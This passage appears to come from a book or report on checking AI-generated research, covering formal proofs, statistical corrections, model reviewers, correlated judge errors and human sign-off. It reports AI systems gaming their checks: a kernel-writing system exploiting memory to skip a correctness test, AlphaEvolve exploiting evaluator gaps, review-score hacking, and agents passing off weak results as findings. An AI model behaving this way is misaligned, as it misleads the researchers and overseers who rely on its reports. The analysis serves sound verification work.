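OpenAI relied on formal proof to different degrees in its two large releases of 2026. In August it published solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes these solutions to an internal version of Astra. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them all in Lean.

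The 722 October manuscripts were more mixed, with about half unverified at release. OpenAI said that many came with Lean proofs and that the results without them could contain errors. A formal proof should expose a slip like the sign error behind the three withdrawals, but only if the proof and the manuscript make the same claim. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a model could write a correct one and still get a sign wrong in the accompanying prose.

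A model that writes both the formal statement and its proof can misstate the theorem and then prove the incorrect version. In FrontierMath Erdős, the models had no control over the statements. Before relying on a formal proof from any other release, a reader should find out who compared its statement with the theorem in the manuscript.

### Running the code again

Suppose an agent reports that its program recognises 92% of the bird calls in a set of recordings. A script can copy the code and data to a clean computer, set the same random seed, rerun everything and check whether the result is still 92%. If it is, the agent did not invent or mistype the number, and the result did not depend on a stray file on the original machine. Repeating the run with different seeds shows whether the 92% depended on a lucky seed.

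But the script would get 92% again even if the agent had tested the program on recordings it had also used for training, because re-running code repeats any mistakes in the study's design.

Re-running an analysis can reproduce a misleading result. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a dataset and carries a study through to a finished paper. It was run on 36 real datasets, one of which listed 21,263 superconducting materials. On that dataset, the system compared two ways of testing a model that predicts a property of each material. The prediction error was 3.1 to 7 times as large when the test materials came from families the model had never seen as when the materials were split at random. Anyone who re-ran only the random split would get the smaller error every time, and might conclude that the model works on new kinds of material. This comparison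 is itself an automated finding and needs the same scrutiny as any other, but the problem is familiar in machine learning.

### Statistical tests with error control

A statistical test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model is right. Large scans produce more chance findings, so researchers lower the *p*-value threshold when they run many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test needs a *p*-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

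The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. The researcher ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* results. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q*, the maximum the researcher will tolerate. Suppose the smallest of 20 *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With *q* = 0.05, the first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure accepts three results, while Bonferroni would accept one.

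Both methods need the true number of tests, and an agent that tries many analyses can easily leave some out. OmniScientist ran 332 analyses in its 36 studies, or about nine per study. If each analysis were a single independent test and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 in a study with nine analyses would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If the agent reported only that test, the result would appear significant and seem to need no correction.

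Even a sound test does not establish what produced the effect. In one OmniScientist study, the agent examined 750 seismograms that a public earthquake catalogue labels as noise. It found coherent bursts of shaking in 163 of them (21.7%), far more than its null models produced. A figure caption in the paper by Li and colleagues describes this as a discovery that 21.7% of the noise labels "are real events". The test does not establish that, because passing traffic or a faulty instrument could also produce a burst. The rate also varied widely with the equipment, from about 30% for two types of recording channel to 2.4% for a third, which is another reason to inspect the recordings before concluding that the labels are wrong.

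### Rules written in code

OmniScientist also requires its agent to satisfy a long list of rules before moving from one stage to the next. At the idea stage, for instance, the agent must have screened at least five possible projects, and it may not describe its idea as the "first" of its kind. At the experiment stage, it must have run code successfully, loaded the real data, completed at least four analyses and stated how many tests it ran. The headline result must be statistically significant unless the agent reports that it found nothing. When a submission breaks a rule, the system tells the agent which one, and the agent keeps working and resubmits.

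Over the 36 studies the rules led to 115 rejections, and only four studies got through both stages without one. Grouped by cause, the rejections were:

| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| A non-significant analysis presented as a finding | 51 |
| A required entry left blank | 49 |
| The headline result missing or out of place, or an analysis wrongly named for removal | 9 |
| Other rules | 5 |
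| A reported number that appeared in no program output | 1 |

At the experiment stage, 60 of the 87 rejections, or roughly two thirds, concerned the selection of results. Li and colleagues give that fraction for all rejections, but those 60 make up only 52% of the total.

Their explanation for why only one number was invented is that agents normally copy numbers from real output, so they have little reason to make any up. But selection errors are hard to avoid. An agent that has to run several analyses will usually get some weak results, and in 26 of the 36 studies the agent tried to keep at least one of them as a finding.

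The count is still poor evidence that the numbers were right because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, searching only for a number misses most misattributed ones. It is also unclear why one rule requires every reported number to appear in the output while another requires at least 60% of them to appear, since the second would be redundant if the system strictly enforced the first. The 115 rejections also exclude numbers in the draft manuscript, which the system checks separately after the experiment.

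Many of the other rules test only whether the agent has made a statement, not whether it is true. For example, the agent must say whether information about the correct answers has leaked into its method, but any answer will satisfy a rule against blank entries. The requirement is still useful because a written answer gives a later reviewer something specific to check.

A more serious drawback of the rule against weak findings is that it can hide a study's original hypothesis from readers. Once the system rejects a non-significant analysis, the agent moves it to the run log and leaves it out of the paper. Under the instructions, this applies even when the analysis was the main test of the original hypothesis. The agent then picks the strongest supported result as its headline. It still counts the omitted tests when it corrects for multiple testing, which prevents one kind of cheating, but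 someone who reads only the paper may never learn that the original hypothesis was different. This is HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), the practice that Li and colleagues designed the rule to prevent. Reporting the failed analyses in an appendix would be a better solution.

Finally, a rule has to be able to stop a study that fails it. One of the 36 studies used up its allowed steps without passing the experiment check, and the system still wrote a complete manuscript for it.

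### Review by a language model

A model acting as a reviewer receives a manuscript and a list of criteria, and returns scores and comments. Unlike a fixed rule, it can respond to a weak argument or a missing comparison. But its scores mean little until someone compares them with more reliable judgements of the same papers.

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *MLReplicate*. They took eight award-winning papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, reduced each to a description of its hypotheses and experiments, and gave the descriptions to six automated research systems. Of the 48 expected manuscripts, three were never produced and eight were shorter than the three-page minimum. Three AI models reviewed the remaining 37 on the platform of a conference for AI-written research, and ten were accepted.

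Three people then reviewed each accepted paper. All had research experience in machine learning, and they knew that AI systems had written the papers. Their average ratings for every system fell between "borderline reject" and "reject". They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. (The abstract words this as if it were a share of the papers accepted, but the results section makes clear that it is a share of the human evaluations.)

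The worst paper came from a system called AI Researcher, and all three human reviewers gave it a strong reject. Reviewers found unfilled template slots such as "Dataset Name" and "Metric 1" in its experimental section. A few lines of code could have caught these, so even a team that uses model reviewers should run simple rule-based checks first.

If none of the 37 papers deserved acceptance, the automated review's false pass rate was 10 in 37, or 27%. The real rate could be higher or lower, because no humans reviewed the 27 rejected papers. The missing reviews also weaken Gaddipati and colleagues' suggestion that automated review is suitable for coarse filtering, which they base on the ten accepted papers. For those ten, automated and human scores agreed fairly well on soundness (a correlation of 0.77) but hardly at all on the overall rating (0.29, not statistically significant). The systems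 that wrote the papers also used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well behind the best available.

OmniScientist's scores show why the wording of the criteria matters. Two model judges gave its papers an average of 6.3 out of 10 overall and 7.7 for factual accuracy, the highest-scoring criterion. The judges were instructed to check the headline numbers against a list of results that the system itself had produced. A high score for factual accuracy therefore means that the paper agreed with the system's own records, which could be wrong.

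*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of such scores. The team's system starts from an existing paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. DeepReviewer, one of the three model reviewers in MLReplicate, gave the system's papers 5.75 on average, while three earlier systems scored between 2.75 and 3.30. Yet the team's own inspection and reviews from a conference for AI-driven research identified important limitations. The risks listed in the report include fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect and "review-score hacking", where a system learns to raise its review scores without doing better research.

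### When the producer learns to beat the check

Suppose a search generates 10,000 programs and one in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring code, for a total of about ten exploits. If these score higher than every legitimate program, the search will return one of them as its best result. Evolutionary systems make this worse because they build new candidates from the highest scorers, so an exploit can spread. A false pass rate measured on ordinary candidates is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the winning candidate is an exploit.

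Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, released in February 2025, wrote kernels, which here means small programs for graphics processors, not Lean's kernel. An evaluator ran each one, compared its output with a reference answer, and measured its speed. Sakana announced that some were 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Within days, outside programmers tested the published code and found that some of the speed-ups were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Outside programmers explained that a program could pick up the reference answer left in the computer's memory without calculating anything. Sakana then tightened the evaluator.

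Mathematical evaluators have similar loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and describe how it exploited weaknesses in the way they had set some of them up. One weakness was testing a condition at a limited number of points when it must hold everywhere. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a curve stays above zero at 1,000 evenly spaced points, the search can find a curve that scores better by dipping below zero between them. Testing more points makes the gaps smaller but doesn't remove them. A safer evaluator uses exact arithmetic or computes a guaranteed lower bound for the curve on each interval.

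HorizonMath, a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. A model could pass by typing in the number itself, so the benchmark uses a second language model to reject such answers. Whether the numerical test can be gamed therefore depends on the second model's judgement.

Comparator is designed on the assumption that a submitter might cheat. An agent could alter its own copy of Mathlib, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, run hidden code while Lean processes the file, or use a debugging option to turn off the kernel. Comparator therefore takes only the text of the proof, processes it in isolation on a clean copy of Lean, and compares every definition the statement depends on with the approved version. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolation software, but that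 is far less code than a separate scoring program for every problem.

Most fields have nothing like Comparator. A practical defence is to keep a second check out of the search and apply it only to the winning candidates. If the team returns candidates that fail this check to the search and tries again, the search will gradually come to optimise for the second check as well.

### How to measure a check

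To measure how accurate a check is, a team needs both true and false findings whose status it already knows. The Kepler planet search is a good model because the astronomers could not look up the right answers and had to create test cases with known answers.

NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of nearly 200,000 stars. A planet that passes in front of its star causes small dips in brightness at regular intervals, but noise in the star or the instrument can produce the same pattern. Detection software flagged about 34,000 series of possible dips, and a program called the Robovetter selected the planet candidates from these. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Robovetter was tested.

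To see how many real planets the Robovetter would keep, they added artificial planetary dips to the real data and ran the software on the result. *Completeness*, *t* in the odds formula, is the share of true findings that a check passes. Here it was the share of detected artificial dips that the Robovetter accepted.

They also needed data that contained realistic noise and no planets. One method was to invert the brightness measurements, so that real dips became bumps and any dips in the inverted data had to be false. Another was to shuffle the order of the observations, so that the dips from real planets no longer recurred regularly but much of the noise kept its characteristics. The share of these false signals that the Robovetter rejected is its catch rate, *c*.

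*Reliability* is the share of accepted findings that are true. It depends on the number of false alarms in the real data as well as on the catch rate. Suppose the check rejects *r* real detections and accepts *a*. If nearly all the rejected ones are false alarms, there were about *r*/*c* false alarms altogether, and the check let through *r*(1 − *c*)/*c* of them. So

reliability ≈ 1 − *r*(1 − *c*)/(*ac*).

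If a check rejects 10,000 detections, accepts 200 and has a catch rate of 99%, about 101 of the accepted detections are false, so the reliability is only about 50%. With a catch rate of 98%, the formula gives 204 false alarms, more than the number of accepted detections, so the entire list could be noise. The catch rate of such a check therefore has to be measured more precisely than to the nearest percentage point.

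The Kepler results varied just as sharply with the type of planet. For orbits shorter than 100 days, completeness was above 85% and reliability above 98%. For faint signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, completeness was 76.7% and reliability 50.5%. An average over the whole catalogue would have hidden these weaker results in the region where astronomers look for planets like Earth.

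These figures also depend on how realistic the artificial data are. If real planets produce dips that differ from the simulated ones, the completeness estimate is wrong. The reliability figure covers false alarms from stellar and instrumental noise, but not pairs of stars that eclipse each other and look like a planet, which need separate tests.

The same method would work for a research agent. The 115 rejections at OmniScientist show how often its rules were triggered, but not how many false findings got past them. Li and colleagues could shuffle the labels in each of their 36 datasets to remove any real relationship between data and labels, then count how often the system still reported that a hypothesis about such a relationship was supported. If it never did, they could say with 95% confidence that it would do so in at most about 8% of such cases. They could also plant known effects in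 other copies of the data to measure completeness. At the $2.63 per paper they report for their main model, 36 shuffled runs would cost less than $100.

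## When a second source counts as independent

Planted errors can show how often one check fails. When a finding has to pass two checks, it also matters whether they fail on the same findings. Suppose two of your friends say that a café opens on Mondays. Their agreement is good evidence if one saw it open last Monday and the other phoned the owner. If both looked at the same out-of-date website, the second answer adds nothing to the first, even if the friends have never met.

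A second source is *independent* of the first if, given that a finding is false, the second is no likelier to endorse it because the first did:

P(second endorses | false, first endorsed) = P(second endorses | false).

The condition "given that a finding is false" is needed because two accurate sources will usually agree by being right. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that they depend on each other, and a team can measure dependence only on findings it already knows to be true or false.

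Two sources can be independent for one kind of error but not for another. If two laboratories buy the same contaminated chemical, the contamination will affect both sets of results, but neither laboratory will repeat the other's arithmetic mistakes.

### Five kinds of second source

| Second source | Errors it can expose | Errors it can share with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition: the same system does the same task again | Random slips and lucky seeds | Anything systematic |
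| Re-analysis: someone else analyses the same data | Coding mistakes, and results that depend on one analyst's choices | Bad measurements and chance patterns in the sample |
| Replication: the same method on new data | Chance patterns and faults peculiar to the first sample | Biases of the method or instrument |
| A different method | Biases of the first method | Assumptions that both methods make |
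| A literature match | Conflicts with earlier results, and claims that are not new | Errors in the literature that the system learned from |

Suppose an agent analyses data from a thousand sleep trackers and claims that people sleep twenty minutes less when the moon is full. If it runs the analysis again, it will probably get the same answer. A second analyst who works from the same data might discover that the agent had mixed up time zones. Data from another thousand wearers would show whether the effect was a fluke. But if the tracker's light sensor counts a bright room as wakefulness, the new wearers will show the effect too. Only another method, such as recording brain waves, would expose that mistake.

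A published paper that reports the same effect is also good support if it did not influence the agent's analysis. If the paper was in the model's training data and the model kept adjusting its analysis until the expected effect appeared, the match provides almost no support. People often claim that a finding is both true and new, but a match in the literature makes it less likely to be new even as it makes it more likely to be true.

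In a recent example from mathematics, two different methods gave the same result. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe Anthropic's August 2026 report that an unreleased Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The previous best figure was about 42%. A separate proof by a different method later gave the same bounds. Because the methods differ, a flaw in one proof is unlikely to produce the same number in the other.

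Later papers can build on a result without corroborating it. The first two papers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction accept it as stated and examine what it depends on. Neither checks the proof, though both would count as signs of acceptance in a simple citation count.

### The cost of shared errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the second source passed 43 true candidates and 10% of the 190 false ones that had passed the automated check, so 69% of the remaining candidates were true. If shared errors raise that 10% to 40%, 76 false candidates remain instead of 19, and only 43 of the 119 remaining candidates (36%) are true.

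Testing the second source by itself might not reveal the problem, because its false pass rate can be the same whether or not its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it would pass 95 of the original 950 false candidates, or 10%. If its errors are independent, about 19 of those 95 will be among the 190 that passed the first check. In the bad case, 76 of them will be.

The *correlation* of the errors, *r*, expresses the same problem on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two sources always fail together. In the bad case both checks pass 8% of the 950 false candidates (76), whereas independent checks would both pass 2% (19). The correlation is the difference between these shares, divided by the standard deviations of the two checks' errors:

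*r* = (0.08 − 0.02) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

Studies of language models have found correlations of about this size.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Teams often ask several models to judge the same item and treat a majority as stronger evidence than one verdict. Suppose there are *n* judges, each judge's errors have variance *v*, and every pair of judges has error correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A panel of *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

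*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The panel counts as *n* votes when *r* = 0 and as one vote when *r* = 1. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine model judges are worth about two independent votes. If *r* is the correlation between judges, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8*r*) votes, so a value of exactly two votes means *r* = 3.5/8, or about 0.44. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, Kohli measured a correlation of 0.440 and a panel worth 1.99 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.3 votes.

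The paper's headline figure comes from a different task and is slightly higher, at 2.18 votes with a correlation of 0.391. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

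All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. (To know which judge is best, of course, one already needs the answers.)

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that closely divided the human annotators. But ambiguity can't explain most of the effect. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers.

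Using models from different companies did not help much. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, but this estimate uses random draws from the pooled human answers rather than following ten individuals from item to item.

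Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are still correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the panel of three is worth about 1.4 independent votes. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

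The same team also tested ten weaker judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two prompts. Their correlation was only 0.21, and together they were worth about 3.5 votes. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was worth 3.8 votes, twice as many as the six alone, because the two groups made largely different mistakes.

However, a panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate, because the formula measures only how much the votes overlap, and poor judges' votes can overlap very little. On RewardBench, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel did best on a second dataset, on response safety, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The paper's introduction says that mixing gave the highest majority-vote accuracy, but this is true only of the second dataset.

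Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

Neither study tested judges on scientific findings, so 0.44 and 0.56 can't be assumed to hold for a panel that reviews proofs or gene lists, where the correlation could be higher or lower. A team can measure the correlation by testing its panel on findings with known answers. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

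### Hidden common sources

Two judges can make the same errors without communicating. Language models learn from overlapping text, so if a popular textbook misstates a theorem, several models may accept a proof that relies on the wrong version. Shared training text is a plausible explanation for the correlations above, but neither study establishes it. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty, the correlation between leading models on RewardBench barely changed, and they say that their experiment does not identify the cause.

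Agents with web access can also agree because they found the same page. If two agents solve a benchmark problem after finding a forum post with the answer, their agreement shows only that both can find a posted answer. The team may then overestimate how well the agents will do on an open problem, which has no posted answer.

Reference answers may not be independent of the judge model they are used to test. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because models such as GPT-4o and Claude had helped decide the right answers in several categories. If those models set a wrong answer, a judge model from the same family that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

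Perhaps the easiest case to miss is when researchers themselves supply the result they later treat as confirmed. A biologist who suspects that a certain protein blocks an infection might upload a draft grant application and ask an assistant to correct the English. A month later, in a project where the assistant can still read the draft, she asks which protein is most likely to block the infection, and the assistant repeats the guess from her draft.

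A team can look for links between two sources by listing what each had access to before it answered, including data, papers, prompts and earlier conversations. It should also withhold the first source's verdict from the second until the second has given its own. Neither precaution shows what a model learned in training, which is the subject of much of the argument over Anthropic's enzymes.

### Anthropic's enzymes and the Copenhagen group

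On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result of its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*. The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked for some 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20.

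One agent found a long series of regularly spaced DNA repeats beside one of the enzyme genes. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and passed the candidate to the scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. ART consists of the enzyme, the repeats (each about 200 DNA letters long) and a partner gene. It occurs in "jumbo phages", unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

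A 2021 study in the Journal of Virology had already described one such enzyme and a non-coding stretch of DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic claimed that Claude had recognised the repeats and connected the three parts.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years under the nickname "jumbotrons". They had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier but had not published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them. So the agent's literature search could at best have shown that nobody had published the pattern.

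Mestre had also used Claude heavily in this research. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and that he told Anadolu Agency that extensions gave it access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack. He wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of ART. Mestre says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot prove Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

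That explanation doesn't require a leak. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts chose the enzyme family, the examples and the database, and choosing well where to look can be a large part of a discovery. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the experts contributed.

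Yoon and colleagues support their account with session transcripts, which they say show Claude identifying the family by reading the DNA directly. They attribute this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did during the 21 hours, but weaker evidence of what the model already knew, because a model that had learned that these phages contain something interesting could also "notice" the repeats.

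Running the same search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group found the repeats would help test the training-leak explanation. If that model also picked out ART, a leak would look much less likely. A failure would settle little, since an older model might be less capable.

The dispute affects how strongly the two groups' agreement supports the finding. If Anthropic's account is right, the two groups recognised the same pattern separately, which makes it less likely that the agents read structure into noise. That is a real risk, given that Mestre says the RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. If the model learned from his drafts, there is only one source. Even on Anthropic's account, the agreement is limited evidence, because both groups relied on the same 2022 experiment to argue that infected bacteria produce RNA from the repeats, and any fault in that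 experiment would have misled them both.

Better evidence came from a new experiment. Anthropic's scientists put the repeat region into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and again found small RNAs from the repeats, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. This result doesn't depend on how anyone came to look at the repeats, but no laboratory outside Anthropic has confirmed it yet. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and the system's function is unknown.

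Other support is weaker than it looks. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the find "genuinely intriguing", but he was giving an opinion, not reporting a test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* also notes that Anthropic released his remarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes ART more plausible but does not replicate it.

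Anthropic's next project had a more thorough laboratory test. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the protein that forms "vaults", hollow structures in animal and plant cells. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), researchers put 44 of the candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded soluble, purifiable protein, and electron microscopy confirmed that seven of these formed vault-like structures. Those seven are well supported because a sequence search and a microscope image go wrong for different reasons. The 29 genes that yielded no usable protein should stay on hold, because the experiment never tested whether their proteins form vaults.

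Mestre raised a similar suspicion about the vaults because he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic again denied any influence. The structures are visible under the microscope regardless of who is right.

The argument over the Navier–Stokes proof is similar. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related equations with Claude and with OpenAI's agent Codex. He says that OpenAI had heard about his group's progress before it started its run. OpenAI says it looked into this and found that his Codex prompts had played no part. Whether his group's work influenced the run affects who deserves credit, but not whether the proof is valid.

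### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist and Robin

The clearest examples of independent corroboration come from systems that suggest a drug, which is then tested in living cells. *Nature* published papers on two of these systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, on 19 May 2026. Co-Scientist uses a group of agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses in a kind of tournament. In Robin, an agent called Finch analyses the laboratory data. The results below come from Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026).

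| | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Disease that people chose | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Dry age-related macular degeneration, a cause of blindness |
| Drug that the system chose | KIRA6, not previously tested in this cancer | Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan |
| Laboratory result | Killed leukaemia cells at doses up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells | Raised the rate at which retinal cells clear debris to 1.89 times that of untreated controls |
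| Still a hypothesis | That it is safe and works in patients | That it slows or reverses loss of sight |

People ran the assays, though both papers call for closer links to automated laboratories. As in Burger's case of a model that only supplies ideas, the cells' response does not depend on the system that suggested the drug. These tests therefore nearly meet the definition of independence, at least for errors in the literature and the models' reasoning.

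Re-analysing the same data can catch mistakes in the analysis, but not faults in the assay. Finch analysed Robin's laboratory data, and human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw files. Their agreement makes a mistake by Finch unlikely, especially if the analysts did not know its answer in advance. But if something was wrong with the cells or the way people handled them, Finch and the analysts would have made the same error. To check for this, another laboratory would have to repeat the assay with its own cells.

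Robin also suggested measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on. Activity of ABCA1, a gene already linked to the disease, had risen threefold. This fits the idea that ripasudil helps through that gene, but the gene's activity could also have risen as a side effect. Researchers could test the idea by disabling ABCA1 and seeing whether the drug still works.

In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed that the hypotheses from both systems largely recombine facts already in the literature. The hypotheses draw on the papers that reported those facts, so those papers cannot count as a second source. The cell assays can, but only for effects measured in cells. Robin's developers describe its outputs as hypotheses that still need standard preclinical and clinical tests.

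## How human sign-off is designed

Automated checks and second sources supply evidence, but a person has to decide whether it is enough to accept a finding. The finding stays at a human checkpoint until that person decides and records the decision by signing off.

Suppose a local history society uses software to read old parish registers and propose family links, for instance that the Anna Berg who married in 1851 is the Anna Berg baptised in 1829. If a volunteer must approve each link before it appears in the society's public family tree, that approval step is a checkpoint.

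People can also be involved without being able to stop a wrong link. A volunteer who watches a chart of the number of links proposed per parish is monitoring, and one who tells the software to work on the 1850s next is steering. An email listing the thirty links the software added overnight is only a notification.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a monitoring tool for automated research. It was tried on papers by FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours from February 2026. AIMC plots papers by topic, novelty and automated review score so that researchers can spot recurring weaknesses and choose what to read. It does not validate claims, as Pal and Mueller state, and a paper's status doesn't change if nobody chooses to open it.

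People steer the system before there is a finding to check. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) presents a tool that turns a person's hypothesis into a draft manuscript and aims to greatly reduce the steering this requires. Choosing a good hypothesis may raise the base rate of true findings, but it does not test the manuscript.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists three common ways to build human oversight into an agent: approval before a consequential action, review after it, and escalation, where the agent works alone until a warning sign such as low confidence stops it. Approving an experiment in advance doesn't check what the agent later concludes from it. Review afterwards is a checkpoint on the finding only if the finding has to wait for it. With escalation, people see only the findings that set off a warning, so a mistake the agent is confident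 about can go through unread.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether a checkpoint is real by following a decision through the system to see whether a rejection changes what can happen next. When the writer applied this test to an approval queue that existed only to reserve certain decisions for people, the queue failed.

### What the designer has to decide

Whoever sets up a checkpoint has to settle who decides, what to show them and what to hide, what question they answer, how long they have, what happens if they don't respond, and what their signature means.

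The person deciding needs to know enough to notice the likely errors, and preferably has no stake in the answer. These criteria can conflict, because the volunteer who knows the most about the Bergs may be a Berg who hopes to be related to a famous sea captain. In that case, the society could ask a second volunteer to decide separately.

The volunteers also need to see the evidence. If the screen shows both register entries, they can notice that the two Annas had different fathers. From "same name, same village, 97% match" alone, they can judge little more than whether the summary sounds plausible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this epistemic access, which means that a person must be able to get the evidence they need before the decision takes effect.

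The wording of the question also affects whether people look at the evidence. They can answer "Approve this link?" without looking at anything, but they have to read the entries to answer "Do both entries name the same father?" Somebody else can also check that second answer later.

Blinding means hiding information that could bias the decision. Hiding the software's 97% confidence stops a volunteer from relying on it, and hiding the first volunteer's verdict helps keep the second one independent. Blinding can also hide useful information, such as the fact that this version of the software often confuses two villages.

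The number of errors that get through depends partly on what happens when reviewers don't respond. Suppose links go public after a week unless someone objects. If volunteers catch 70% of the errors in the links they read, but read only half of the links in time, they catch 35% of errors overall. Requiring approval instead would keep all unread links out of the tree, including the true ones.

In *Janus* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what AI agents do, a step that requires human approval stays blocked until a person approves it. If nobody answers by the deadline, the system can record a refusal. The rules in force when a task begins apply until it ends, so nobody can loosen the criterion halfway through. Whoever relays the person's answer signs it, which helps show where the answer came from but not how carefully the person looked. If the signature is meant to confirm that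 someone compared the two register entries, the form has to include that statement.

### First Proof's second batch

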